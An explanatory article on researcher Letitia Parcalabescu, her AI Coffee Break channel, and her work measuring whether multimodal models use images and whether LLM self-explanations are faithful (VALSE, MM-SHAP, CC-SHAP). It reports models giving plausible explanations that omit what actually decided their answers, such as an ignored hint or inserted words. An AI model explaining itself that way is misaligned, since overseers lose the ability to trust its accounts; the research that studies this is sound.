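# Letitia Parcalabescu: AI Coffee Break and the faithfulness of AI models' explanations of themselves

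## Parcalabescu's career and the AI Coffee Break channel

Letitia Parcalabescu (Letiția Pârcălăbescu in Romanian spelling) is a researcher in natural language processing, the part of computer science that deals with human language. She works at Aleph Alpha Research, part of an AI company in Heidelberg, Germany, and hosts the YouTube channel AI Coffee Break with Letitia, where she explains new machine learning papers. Her own papers are mostly about what an AI model bases its answers on. She first studied whether a model that receives a picture and a question uses the picture at all, and later whether the reasons a model gives for an answer reflect how it reached that answer.

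An example from her doctoral years shows how the two questions connect. In *Keeping AI Honest*, a profile for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, Mariani reports that models of that time typically answered "two" when asked how many cats were in a picture of several, even if it showed six. The wording alone allows a decent guess, because people seldom ask "how many" about one cat or none, and hardly anyone counts hundreds. Suppose the picture does show two cats. The model answers "two" and, when asked why, writes that one cat is on the sofa and the other on the windowsill. The answer is right and the reason is sensible, but the model may have got "two" from the wording and used the picture only afterwards, to write the reason.

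A self-explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for its own answer. The sentence about the sofa is a post-hoc explanation, a self-explanation written after the answer. If a model instead writes out its reasoning before it answers, researchers call that text a chain of thought (CoT). Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reflects the process that produced the answer. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a person, whether or not it is faithful. The explanation about cats on the sofa and the windowsill is plausible but, in this story, unfaithful. "Two is the usual answer to questions like this" would be faithful but wouldn't persuade anyone that the model had counted.

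Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, also produce plausible explanations that may not match their actual reasoning, according to a research summary at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal.

A chain of thought seems more trustworthy, since the model writes it before answering and can use it. *Unreliable narrators*, by the Alberta AI institute Amii, covers experiments that test this, including some in which researchers inserted a mistake into the chain. The mistakes hurt performance most on difficult benchmarks and when they came early. Amii concludes that a chain of thought doesn't faithfully show how the model works and that nobody should use it to ensure safety. The inserted mistakes alone don't support that conclusion. If a corrupted step spoils the answer, the model was relying at least partly on the written steps, as it apparently was on hard problems.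 Easy problems give more reason for suspicion, because an answer that survives a corrupted chain may never have needed the chain.

### From physics to computational linguistics

Parcalabescu went to a German school in Brașov, Romania, and came to Heidelberg University in 2013 on a scholarship for graduates of German schools abroad. According to the CV on her university page, she finished a bachelor's degree in physics in 2016, another in applied computer science in 2017 and a master's in physics in 2018. Her theses had somewhat less to do with physics than the degree titles suggest. Two were about tracking cells, and the third was about segmenting drone data so that software could reconstruct a scene in three dimensions. She told Mariani that she does not see herself very much as a physicist, though she finds statistical physics and the theory of neural networks "really, really similar".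 She was drawn to programming by the immediate feedback of seeing whether code runs. Research on faithfulness lacks that feedback, because there is no list of a model's real reasons to check its explanations against.

Parcalabescu began work under Anette Frank at Heidelberg's Department of Computational Linguistics on 1 January 2019, according to her page *Letitia Parcalabescu*. She spent half a year on qualifying studies, then worked on her doctorate from July 2019 until her defence on 19 July 2024. Her thesis, *Measuring the Contributions of Vision and Text Modalities in Multimodal Transformers*, was graded summa cum laude. A modality is a kind of input, such as text or images, and a transformer is the type of neural network used in LLMs. During those years, she and her co-authors built VALSE, which tests whether models check a caption against the image, and MM-SHAP, which measures how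 much each modality contributes to a prediction. The later CC-SHAP compares what a model draws on for its answer with what it draws on for its explanation.

Aleph Alpha invited Parcalabescu to give a talk in January 2024. Her university post ended that August, and she then joined the company's research division. There, according to In-Mind's *Letitia Parcalabescu*, she trains reasoning models that are interpretable by design and prepares data for large-scale pre-training, the first and longest stage of making an LLM.

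### Ms. Coffee Bean

The channel grew out of Parcalabescu's teaching during the pandemic. Her internet connection was too slow to stream classes, so she recorded them. She dates the "birth of Ms. Coffee Bean", the animated bean who became the channel's mascot, to 31 May 2020. Every summer from 2020 through 2024, she taught a master's course on learning without annotated data (training models on examples that nobody has labelled by hand).

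At first, only the channel's animated coffee bean appeared on screen, because Parcalabescu was camera-shy and worried about being judged. She began showing her face once the videos had gained an audience, but she kept the bean. MCML's *Digdeep Podcast* (2026), an episode notice from the Munich Center for Machine Learning, still describes a channel on which the bean explains current research in short videos.

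Parcalabescu does not really consider herself a science communicator. She told Mariani that she had no wish to make "the millionth video" on how a neural network works, and added, "I want to explain a paper that was published yesterday". She says authors often have trouble making clear what they mean, so it takes someone with expertise to untangle it. Usually nobody has yet repeated the experiments in such a new paper, so a good explainer can tell viewers what the authors did and what they believe follows from it, but not whether the result will hold up.

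Mariani describes the channel's audience as fellow researchers and enthusiasts. When Parcalabescu attended the Heidelberg Laureate Forum in 2022, the eminent computer scientist Lenore Blum had seen the channel and was looking for her. But *Coffee Break AI* (James, 2024), a listing on a site for sharing professional resources, recommends the videos to beginners who want to learn the terminology. MCML says Parcalabescu aims to make complex AI topics more accessible at a time when public understanding lags behind use. System prompts, which MCML's notice mentions, illustrate why this lag matters. They are standing instructions that shape how a model responds, and users often do not see them, so they cannot tell from an answer what went into it.

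Alongside the channel, Parcalabescu co-hosted two episodes of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk in July 2021 and co-founded Explanation Mark, a small science communication business, that August. She has also explained AI to groups of children as young as five, and found ninety minutes of that more exhausting than teaching at university.

### Some of the explainers

Several of the channel's subjects are relevant to how far people can trust what a model writes, including the training that turns a raw language model into a conversational assistant. In a post for the channel's free newsletter, indexed on Reletter as *AI Coffee Break with Letitia*, Parcalabescu explains direct preference optimization (DPO). She compares it with the older standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which she calls effective but "complex, costly, and sometimes unstable".

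RLHF has three stages. First, people compare pairs of answers and mark the one they prefer. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to adjust the language model until its answers score well, with a penalty for differing too much from the original version.

DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in May 2023, keeps the comparisons and drops both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. What makes this possible is a piece of algebra. Given the penalty, one can write down the ideal model for any reward: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Turn the formula around and it gives the reward that any model implies:

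$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

Here $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training gives to answer $y$ after prompt $x$, $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability for the same answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The term $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in a comparison of two answers to the same prompt. This leaves the gap between the implied rewards of the preferred and rejected answers, which a standard formula, the logistic function, turns into a predicted chance that a person prefers the first. Training raises this chance for the choices people actually made. With $\beta=0.1$, if the model has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one, the gap is about 0.14 and the predicted chance is roughly 53%.

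Parcalabescu's complaint about RLHF fits Lambert's account in *Lecture 6*, part of a course on such training. He recalls that many groups were struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open when the DPO paper appeared. He says it then took until about the autumn of 2023 for people to find the right data and settings to make DPO work.

Neither method does much to make a model's explanations faithful. Someone comparing two answers sees only the text, not the computation behind it, so their preference can reward an explanation for being plausible but can't directly reward it for describing the model accurately.

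Another newsletter post is about o1, the model that OpenAI released in September 2024. Before it answers, o1 produces a long chain of thought that OpenAI keeps private. Parcalabescu tries to work out how reinforcement learning trained the model to do this. The training procedure is also private, and she writes, "We speculate based on all the breadcrumbs we could find". People who read o1's answers could not inspect its full chain of thought or test whether it was faithful.

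In January 2025 the channel covered *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, a paper that does away with much of the written chain of thought. An LLM normally works one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It computes a long list of numbers, the hidden state, converts that into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and uses it as the next input. The paper's method, Coconut, skips the conversion during reasoning and feeds the last hidden state straight back in. The rationale is that most words in a chain of thought only keep the text coherent, while a few critical ones need complex planning, so putting every step into words may be a poor use of computation. If this is right, reasoning may improve. But the steps that stay in numbers leave no text for a person to read, and interpreting the numbers is harder than checking whether text is faithful.

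The November 2025 video on VaultGemma belongs to privacy. LLMs sometimes memorise details from their training data, including a name or a phone number that occurred only once. VaultGemma is a Google model with one billion parameters (adjustable numbers), trained from scratch with differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any single training example can affect the result. Take two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one example. A training procedure $M$ is differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible outcomes,

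$$P[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}P[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

where $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are small numbers that the developers fix. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta$ close to zero, adding the example can make no outcome more than about 11% likelier. The usual way to achieve this is to cap the influence of each example on every training step and then add random noise, which drowns out whatever one example contributed.

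Google Research's *VaultGemma* reports that the noise makes training less stable and requires much larger batches (the sets of examples that the model processes together) and more computation. Large batches help because they spread the same noise over more examples. The guarantee covers only single examples, so the model can still reveal a phone number that appears in many documents.

Differential privacy, like faithfulness, is about influence. Its bound follows from how the developers trained the model, so it doesn't depend on what the model writes about its own training data.

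After her defence, Parcalabescu made a special episode about her own research, because viewers had asked about her doctorate, the work in it and the difficulties along the way. In September 2024 she presented the last part of that work at the Datafest conference in Yerevan. Her talk covered how to measure whether language models' explanations of themselves agree with their answers, including for models that also take images.

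## 2021–2023: testing whether models use the image

Answering "two" to every "how many" question is an example of unimodal collapse, in which a model that takes several kinds of input in effect relies on only one. This shortcut scores well when the test questions resemble the training data, but fails without warning when they don't. Parcalabescu and her co-authors first built tests on which such shortcuts fail, and later developed a measure that doesn't depend on whether the model's answer is right.

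### What makes a task multimodal

Some questions about a picture can be answered without it, so whether the picture matters depends on the task. In *What is Multimodality?*, Parcalabescu, Trost and Frank (2021) built their definition around this dependence. They reject two common ways of telling modalities apart. The first goes by the human senses. It correctly separates speech from print, but it puts photographs and print in the same modality because people see both, and it has no place for infrared, which people can't perceive. The second goes by how a computer encodes the data. It separates photographs from text, but it also counts one photograph saved as a PNG and as a JPEG as two modalities.

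Their own definition depends on what the learning system receives after any pre-processing and what the task needs from it. A task is multimodal if its inputs or outputs have different representations, or if they consist of different basic units of information, so that no one-to-one mapping converts one into the other without losing something the task requires. PNG and JPEG therefore normally count as one modality, but not when the task depends on transparency, which only PNG stores. Speech transcribed by software counts as text if the task needs only the words, but speech is a separate modality if the task is to detect hesitation.

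The drawback is that someone has to decide what a task requires before counting its modalities. Parcalabescu and colleagues accept this and conclude that "there is no multimodal input, output, or data per se". In the cat example, a set of questions whose answer is usually "two" is therefore a poor multimodal test, even if it includes many photographs.

### Counting

*Seeing past words* (Parcalabescu, Gatt and colleagues, 2020), presented at the same 2021 workshop, tested for the shortcut in ViLBERT, ViLBERT 12-in-1 (a version further trained on twelve tasks) and LXMERT. All three are encoders, which here means models that score how well an image and a text match, whereas decoders generate text word by word.

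The preliminary task was to tell a photograph's own caption from a random one. ViLBERT got about 97% right. LXMERT scored 86% on one collection of photographs and 68% on another that it had not been trained on. The researchers suspected catastrophic forgetting, in which later training erases an earlier skill, because LXMERT's last ten rounds of training were on question answering.

For the counting test, they took "how many" questions from an existing dataset and turned the right and wrong answers into statements, such as "There are 3 magnets on the bottom of the fridge". The wrong statements are called foils, which are captions made wrong by changing one small phrase. Without extra training, ViLBERT accepted about three quarters of the true statements but rejected only about a quarter of the foils, so it mostly answered "match" whether or not the statement was true. An easier test required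 only that the true statement score higher than the foil. ViLBERT passed 49–57% of the time and the 12-in-1 version 70–77%, compared with 50% for guessing.

The researchers also blanked out the number and had LXMERT fill it in. It was right more than 80% of the time when the answer was "one" or "two", 16% of the time for "three", under 1% for "five", and never for "seven" to "thirteen". On a more balanced set of pictures, 51% of its wrong guesses were "two". It also filled in "two" for the number of sides of an octagon.

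Extra training on counting helped, and the 12-in-1 version then ranked the true statement first 83% of the time. But when the researchers trained the two ViLBERT models only on pictures whose correct number was even, and tested them on odd ones, the score fell to between 11% and 18%, far worse than guessing. In training, odd numbers had appeared only in foils, so the models apparently learned that odd numbers are wrong. A model able to count might have learned the same thing, which makes the result slightly weaker evidence that these models can't count. Parcalabescu and colleagues attribute the poor counting to skewed training data and a failure to pick out separate objects in the image. The even-and-odd result is good evidence for the first explanation but provides little evidence about the second.

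### VALSE

*VALSE* (Parcalabescu, Cafagna and colleagues, 2021) extended the use of foils to six linguistic phenomena: existence, plurality, counting, spatial relations, actions and coreference (working out what a pronoun refers to).

A good foil must be false of the picture but as ordinary a sentence as the caption, or a model can detect it from the text alone. For existence, counting and coreference, simple swaps were enough. For spatial relations and actions, the team had language models suggest replacements that fit the sentence. The team also kept word frequencies about equal in captions and foils. "A mother talks to her son" is useless as a foil for "A mother scolds her son", because it is still true. For plurals and spatial relations, another model checked whether the foil contradicted the caption. When this model labeled an action foil as following from its caption, it was wrong up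 to 97% of the time, so the team relied on people to check actions.

Three crowd workers then judged each item without knowing which sentence was the foil. An item was kept if at least two of them chose only the caption as the accurate description, and 87.7% passed. One of the three workers still disagreed on about one in six of the items kept, so a person might not get a perfect score.

The team tested five models that take images and two that take only text, GPT-1 and GPT-2, which had to pick the likelier sentence. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model ranked the caption above the foil, where chance is 50%. Each phenomenon has one test, except for actions.

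| Phenomenon | What the foil changes | GPT-2 (no image) | CLIP | LXMERT | ViLBERT | ViLBERT 12-in-1 | VisualBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | "no animals" / "animals" | 58.0 | 66.9 | 78.6 | 65.5 | 95.6 | 39.7 |
| Plurality | "some flowers" / "exactly one flower" | 51.9 | 56.2 | 64.4 | 61.2 | 72.4 | 45.7 |
| Counting (balanced) | "four zebras" / "six zebras" | 51.6 | 62.1 | 62.2 | 58.6 | 76.7 | 48.2 |
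| Spatial relations | "on a table" / "underneath a table" | 75.0 | 64.3 | 60.2 | 57.2 | 67.7 | 39.7 |
| Actions, verb replaced | "shouts" / "smiles" | 66.8 | 75.6 | 54.8 | 70.7 | 65.9 | 49.2 |
| Actions, roles swapped | who shouts at whom | 76.9 | 68.6 | 45.8 | 68.3 | 58.9 | 44.4 |
| Coreference | "Are they in a zoo?" No / Yes | 54.5 | 52.1 | 46.8 | 47.2 | 75.7 | 49.5 |

One model came close to solving the existence part, but no model came close on any other part. On spatial relations and swapped roles, GPT-2, which was given only the text, beat every model that was also given the image. The foils there are therefore often less plausible sentences than the captions, and a score above chance on those parts doesn't prove that a model used the image. This is also a poor result for the image models, which had the same textual clue as well as the image and still missed foils like "A ball throws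 a tennis player". The best evidence about image use comes from plurality, counting and coreference, where text alone helps a model very little.

These models date from 2019 to 2021, so their scores are out of date. A higher score from a newer model would not settle whether it uses the image either. Mariani notes that developers tend to fix particular mistakes as they come up without fixing the underlying fault, which makes the fault harder to find.

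### Why accuracy is not enough

Deleting the image and measuring how far accuracy drops can fail to show how much a model relies on the image. *MM-SHAP* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2022) describes two such cases. If a model misreads the picture and answers incorrectly, it will probably still be incorrect without the picture, so accuracy doesn't drop even though the picture influenced the answer. If the task is to notice that a photograph of a dog doesn't match a caption about a cat, a model that correctly reports a mismatch will still report one after the photograph is deleted. Earlier studies that relied on accuracy had reached opposite conclusions about LXMERT. Itai Gat and colleagues found that it depended more on text, while Stella Frank and colleagues found that it depended more on images.

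MM-SHAP instead tracks the model's output, for instance the probability it gives that image and caption match, and estimates how much each part of the input moved it. It does this with the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a payout fairly among players who cooperate. A part's Shapley value is its average contribution to the result, taken over all the ways of adding the parts one by one:

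$$\phi_j=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{j\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{j\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts, $S$ is any group of parts without $j$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it receives only that group. The fraction is the proportion of orderings in which exactly the parts in $S$ come before $j$.

Suppose the input has only two parts, the text and the image, and the output is 0.1 with neither, 0.6 with the text alone, 0.2 with the image alone and 0.9 with both. The text raises the output by 0.5 if it is added first (from 0.1 to 0.6) and by 0.7 if it is added second (from 0.2 to 0.9), an average of 0.6. The image raises the output by 0.1 if it is added first and by 0.3 if it is added second, an average of 0.2. The two averages add up to 0.8, the whole rise from 0.1 to 0.9, so the text's share is 0.6 out of 0.8, or 75%.

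### From two parts to forty

In a real calculation, the parts are single text tokens and patches of the image. Parcalabescu and Frank remove a token by replacing it with a neutral placeholder, and a patch by setting its pixels to zero, which makes it black. A typical caption and image have about 40 parts, which can form about a trillion groups, so the researchers run the model on a random sample of $2p+1$ groups for $p$ parts, or 81 in this case. The result for one image is rough, but the errors largely average out over a dataset.

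They then ignore the signs and add up the sizes of the values for each modality:

$$\text{text share}=\frac{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|}{\sum_{\text{text}}|\phi_j|+\sum_{\text{image}}|\phi_j|}$$

Without the absolute values, a word that raised the output by 0.3 and another that lowered it by 0.3 would cancel out, and the text would seem to have had no effect.

Parcalabescu and Frank applied this to six encoders: CLIP, LXMERT and four versions of ALBEF, each with additional training for a different purpose. The four tasks were matching images with captions, two sets of questions about images, and VALSE. The table gives the text shares for correct captions and the VALSE ranking scores, all as percentages.

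| Model | Text share, ordinary captions | Text share, VALSE | VALSE score |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 50.3 | 50.7 | 64.0 |
| LXMERT | 35.5 | 41.9 | 59.6 |
| ALBEF, image search (MSCOCO) | 63.4 | 60.9 | 73.6 |
| ALBEF, image search (Flickr30k) | 61.1 | 60.6 | 72.1 |
| ALBEF, locating objects | 56.6 | 56.0 | 66.0 |
| ALBEF, question answering | 64.1 | 62.4 | 50.7 |

CLIP relied on image and text about equally, LXMERT relied more on the image, and ALBEF relied more on the text. Models can therefore collapse towards either modality, whereas earlier work had suggested that they always collapse towards the same one. The balance also varied with the data. LXMERT's text share was 35.5% when the caption matched the picture and 62.8% when it belonged to another picture. On the two sets of questions, it was 51.5% and 57.8%. The share may be higher for questions than for matching captions because the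 questions' wording gives away likely answers.

The text shares hardly changed with accuracy. One VALSE counting test uses only small numbers. Another pairs true captions that state numbers of four or more with foils that state three or fewer, to catch models biased towards small numbers. LXMERT's score fell from 69.2% on the first to 42.6% on the second, while its text share went from 47.3% to 46.4%. Parcalabescu and Frank see this stability as a strength, because they wanted a measure that doesn't depend on whether the model succeeds. It also means that a text share alone can't diagnose a shortcut such as LXMERT's apparent bias towards small numbers.

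In one example, LXMERT gave a 99.5% probability that a photograph of a phone matched its caption, and 99.4% when the caption wrongly mentioned a keyboard. The image patches showing the phone raised the score for the wrong caption when they should have lowered it. Because the measure sums absolute values, it counts this as use of the image, just as it would count correct use.

### Masks, patches and later uses

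Blacked-out patches are another weakness. Encoders train on whole photographs, so part of the change in output may be a reaction to a strange black square rather than to the missing content. Amit, Kashyap and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Modality Contributions via Disentangling Multimodal Representations*, list this sensitivity to masking among their objections to MM-SHAP. The same problem arises with sound. Morais and Fuentes (2025), in *Investigating Modality Contribution in Audio LLMs for Music*, silenced short segments of a recording. They note that white noise or an average of the neighbouring segments would also be a reasonable mask, though nobody knows which is most neutral.

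Parcalabescu and Frank cut the image into smaller patches when the caption is longer, usually 16 in all, so that the two modalities have similar numbers of pieces. Otherwise the modality with more pieces could score higher just because it has more values to add up. Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, had this problem with videos of up to 180 frames, so they added a second score that averages over the parts of each modality. For VideoLLaMA3 on questions about first-person videos, the video's share was 30% by the sum and 14% by the average. Yet blanking out the whole video cut the model's accuracy from 70% to 44%, so many small contributions can still have a large combined effect.

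With equal numbers of parts, contributions that were only random fluctuations of similar size would still give a share near 50%, because their absolute values add up. A balanced share is therefore weak evidence that a model uses its inputs well. Morais and Fuentes found something like this in MU-LLaMA, which answers questions about music. Its audio share was 50%, but it got only 30% of four-way multiple-choice questions right, and high contributions were scattered across the recordings even when the answer depended on a single sound. Qwen-Audio got 44% right with an audio share of 23%. When it produced the word "bell", the audio that contributed most included the moment when the bell rang. Its audio share was 73% when it was asked to describe the recordings instead of choosing an answer, so the multiple-choice format seems to be much of the reason for the lower figure.

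A single share also doesn't show how the inputs work together. In the worked example, text and image together add 0.2 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley calculation gives half of this to each. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) measures such interactions directly for every pair of image patch and text token. This gives more detail, but a strong interaction doesn't guarantee that the model uses the image correctly. One model answered "orange" when asked the colour of a white bottle top, and there were strong positive interactions between the question and other colourful objects in the fridge.

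Amit and colleagues go further and split the information about the output into what only the text provides, what only the image provides, what both provide and what emerges only from their combination. But their final score compares just the first two quantities, so it again leaves out the interaction. For example, if the output is 1 exactly when two yes-or-no inputs differ, neither input alone provides any information about it, and the score becomes zero divided by zero. To study the interaction, one has to look at the separate quantities.

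## 2023–2024: CC-SHAP and the difference between faithfulness and self-consistency

A model generates its explanations from the input just as it does its answers, so the Shapley calculation behind MM-SHAP works on both. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness of Natural Language Explanations*, used it to build CC-SHAP, which compares the results for the answer and the explanation. They also argued that other researchers' published faithfulness tests measure a weaker property, which they call self-consistency, meaning agreement between a model's answers and explanations. (An unrelated technique, a majority vote over several answers, has the same name.) The version published at the ACL conference in Bangkok in August 2024 includes the distinction in its title, *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*.

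### Edits, hints and corrupted chains

One kind of test, used in *Faithfulness Tests for Natural Language Explanations* by Atanasova, Camburu and colleagues, makes counterfactual edits. It inserts words into a question until the model's answer changes, then looks at the model's explanation of the new answer. Since the inserted words changed the answer, a faithful explanation should mention them. In an example from Parcalabescu and Frank, LLaMA 2-13b was asked which statement is against common sense, that lobsters live in the ocean or that they live in the mountains. It wrongly picked the ocean. When the words "in the least" were inserted into the ocean statement, it switched to the mountains and explained that it is absurd to think lobsters live there. The explanation is right about lobsters but doesn't mention the inserted words, so it counts as unfaithful.

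An explanation can pass this test for bad reasons. If no insertion changes the answer, the explanation passes by default. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2024), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, found that this happened in 10% to 70% of cases with models trained to follow instructions. They point out that such a pass shows how stable the answer is and has nothing to do with the explanation. A model can also pass by repeating the whole question in its explanation, because the explanation will then always include the inserted words.

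Turpin and colleagues instead add a hint to the question and check whether the chain of thought acknowledges it. When Parcalabescu and Frank asked where books can be read, the chat version of Mistral-7B chose "in a backpack". When they added that they thought the answer was "on a shelf", it chose the shelf. Its chain of thought gave the accessibility of books on shelves as a reason and didn't mention the hint. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the model may not recognise the hint's influence, in which case it can't be expected to report it. This is a fair defence of the model, but the explanation still omits something that decided the answer. Researchers have kept using the test, and *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) applies it to models that write long chains of thought.

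Lanham and colleagues corrupt the chain of thought itself by cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording its beginning or replacing it with dots. Suppose a model works out 3! by writing that 1 × 2 × 3 = 6, and the researchers change the 6 to an 8. If the final answer is still 6, the model has not used the written reasoning, and the chain counts as unfaithful. Parcalabescu and Frank object that the model may not have needed the chain, since the question is still in its input.

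### Keeping the story straight

Parcalabescu and Frank point out that in each of these tests, researchers change some text and see what the model writes next. None of the tests examines the model's weights or internal computations. A large model might use different parts of its network for answering and for explaining, and nothing in its training guarantees that the two share any parameters. Its answers and explanations could then match even though largely unrelated processes produced them.

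They compare such testing to a police interrogation. A suspect may keep the story straight for hours before a question exposes a contradiction, and if none does, the police may just not have found the right question. A pass is therefore only provisional. Researchers in the field have missed problems like this before, taking some time to notice that systems for judging whether a conclusion follows from a premise could often give the right verdict without seeing the premise. A test of a model's inner workings would be more like a lie detector, which relies on signs such as blood pressure and sweating that a suspect can't easily suppress.

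Asking people to judge the explanations would only measure plausibility. Parcalabescu and Frank quote a survey by Lyu and colleagues, who argue that people don't know whether an explanation is faithful, and that "if they did, the explanation would be unnecessary". An answer key wouldn't measure faithfulness either, because a faithful explanation of a wrong answer has to describe how the model went wrong.

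Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2024), in *The Probabilities Also Matter*, defend the word "faithfulness" for tests that change the input. They argue that if an inserted word changes a model's output, researchers have learned that the model's real reasoning process depends on that word in that context, and can check whether the explanation reflects this. They also doubt that looking inside a model is a safer method. Burns and colleagues had designed a method to detect from internal activations (the numbers a network computes as it runs) when a model gives an answer it "knows" to be untrue, but later work found that it often picked up features unrelated to knowledge.

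Siegel and colleagues are right that edits provide evidence about the process, but this evidence can only show that an explanation is unfaithful, not establish that it is faithful. When LLaMA 2-13b leaves "in the least" out of its explanation, it has omitted a real cause, and this is clear without examining the network's internals. When an explanation does mention the inserted word, the rest of it may still be invented. *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy* (2024) similarly concludes that passing such tests is necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness.

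Researchers can also improve these tests without looking inside the model. Siegel and colleagues measure how far each inserted word shifts the probabilities of the possible answers, and check whether explanations mention the influential words more often than the others. An explanation that repeats the whole question no longer scores well, because it mentions every word equally. When an inserted word changed Llama 2-70B's answer, the model failed the original test 24% of the time on multiple-choice common-sense questions and 29% of the time on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. But the correlation between a word's influence and whether the explanation mentioned it was 0.08 on the common-sense questions and 0.41 on the others. The common-sense explanations had looked more faithful mainly because they repeated so much of the question.

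Parcalabescu and Frank admit that access to a model's internals wouldn't by itself show whether an explanation is faithful. Nobody has established how much the parameters behind an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation stops being faithful. They leave that problem open and call their own measure a test of self-consistency too.

### How CC-SHAP works

CC-SHAP needs no edited questions. The calculation starts with one output token $t$ and finds the Shapley value $\phi_j^t$ of every input token $j$, which is its average effect on the probability of that output. These values are larger when the output is more probable, so Parcalabescu and Frank divide each by the total size of them all:

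$$r_j^t=\frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\phi_i^t|}$$

Here $N$ is the number of input tokens. An input token that lowers the probability of the output keeps its negative sign. For an output of $T$ tokens, they average these ratios:

$$c_j=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}r_j^t$$

This gives one list of contributions for the answer, $c^A$, and another for the explanation, $c^E$. The score is the cosine similarity of the two lists:

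$$\text{CC-SHAP}=\frac{\sum_j c_j^A c_j^E}{\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^A)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j (c_j^E)^2}}$$

The CC-SHAP score is 1 if the lists have the same proportions, around 0 if they are unrelated, and -1 if every contribution has the opposite sign.

The words of a four-word input might have Shapley values of 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0 for a one-word answer. These add up to 0.5, so the ratios are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0). If the explanation has two words, with ratios of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0) and (0.3, 0.6, 0.1, 0), their average is (0.5, 0.4, 0.1, 0). Multiplying this by the answer's ratios entry by entry and adding up the results gives 0.43. The square root of the sum of squares is about 0.678 for the answer and 0.648 for the explanation. Their product is about 0.44, so the score is 0.43 / 0.44, or about 0.98. An explanation with ratios of (0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.6) draws mostly on the word that the answer didn't use,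 so it scores only 0.06 / 0.46, or about 0.13.

The method works for post-hoc explanations and chains of thought, and it can show which words account for a low score. Because it averages over the explanation, an input word's contributions can cancel out if it makes one part of the explanation likelier and another less likely. MM-SHAP avoids this by using absolute values. The averaging also gives every word of the explanation equal weight. In "lobsters are marine animals that live in the ocean", the word "that" probably depends much more on the words just before it than on the question, yet it counts as much as "marine". Parcalabescu and Frank added a check for the rare tokens that hardly depend on the question, since the division would inflate their tiny contributions.

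### Eleven models and five tasks

Earlier studies were hard to compare because each used its own models and data. Turpin and colleagues, for instance, tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, while Lanham and colleagues tested a model they didn't name. Parcalabescu and Frank therefore built the Comparative Consistency Bank, in which they ran seven existing tests and CC-SHAP on the same eleven open models. Ten were LLaMA 2, Mistral and Falcon models in five pairs, each a base version and a chat version trained further to follow instructions. The eleventh was GPT-2, a much weaker model from 2019. The bank covered five tasks with 100 examples each.

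The table gives some of the results for e-SNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another. The first six rows show the percentage of examples that passed each test.

| Test | LLaMA 2-7b | LLaMA 2-7b chat | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B chat | Falcon-40b | Falcon-40b chat | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual edits (post-hoc) | 65 | 52 | 40 | 60 | 23 | 29 | 58 |
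| Biasing hints (CoT) | 1 | 38 | 1 | 47 | 6 | 21 | 100 |
| Chain cut short | 53 | 27 | 4 | 32 | 1 | 46 | 0 |
| Chain replaced with dots | 57 | 27 | 25 | 38 | 1 | 69 | 0 |
| Mistake added to chain | 58 | 18 | 13 | 26 | 3 | 52 | 0 |
| Chain reworded | 47 | 71 | 67 | 59 | 88 | 51 | 100 |
| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | -0.11 | 0.13 | -0.08 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| CC-SHAP, CoT | -0.02 | 0.09 | -0.11 | 0.18 | 0.15 | -0.03 | 0.00 |

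LLaMA 2-7b looks 1% faithful on one test and 65% faithful on another. GPT-2's chain-of-thought results are even more extreme because its answer stayed the same almost whatever the researchers did to the text. An unchanging answer gets a perfect score on tests where a hint or a rewording shouldn't change the answer, and zero on tests where damaging the chain of thought should.

Parcalabescu and Frank present this disagreement as evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. It shows that the tests can't all be measuring the same thing, but some of them could still measure part of faithfulness. LLaMA 2-7b's 65% is for post-hoc explanations and its 1% is for chains of thought, and a model could be more faithful in one than in the other. Even for a single chain of thought, Siegel and colleagues distinguish whether the text reflects how the model decides from whether the answer depends on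 the text. A chain that influences the answer but doesn't mention a hint the model used should pass Lanham's test and fail Turpin's. The disagreement therefore adds only a little to the case against the tests, which has to rest on the argument about inner workings.

Chat versions usually had higher CC-SHAP scores than base versions. Across the five tasks, they scored higher in 22 of 25 comparisons for post-hoc explanations, where all three exceptions were Falcon-40b, and in 17 of 25 for chains of thought. One of the chain-of-thought exceptions was LLaMA 2-7b on the common-sense task ComVE, where the base version scored 0.09 and the chat version -0.09. The chat versions' scores were still low. On e-SNLI, for example, Mistral's score rose from -0.08 for the base version to 0.18 for the chat version, which is only a little above the score of the badly matched explanation in the worked example.

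Larger models answered more accurately, but the researchers found no relationship between size and self-consistency. They could easily have missed one, since they tested at most two sizes from any family and the only 40-billion-parameter models were Falcons.

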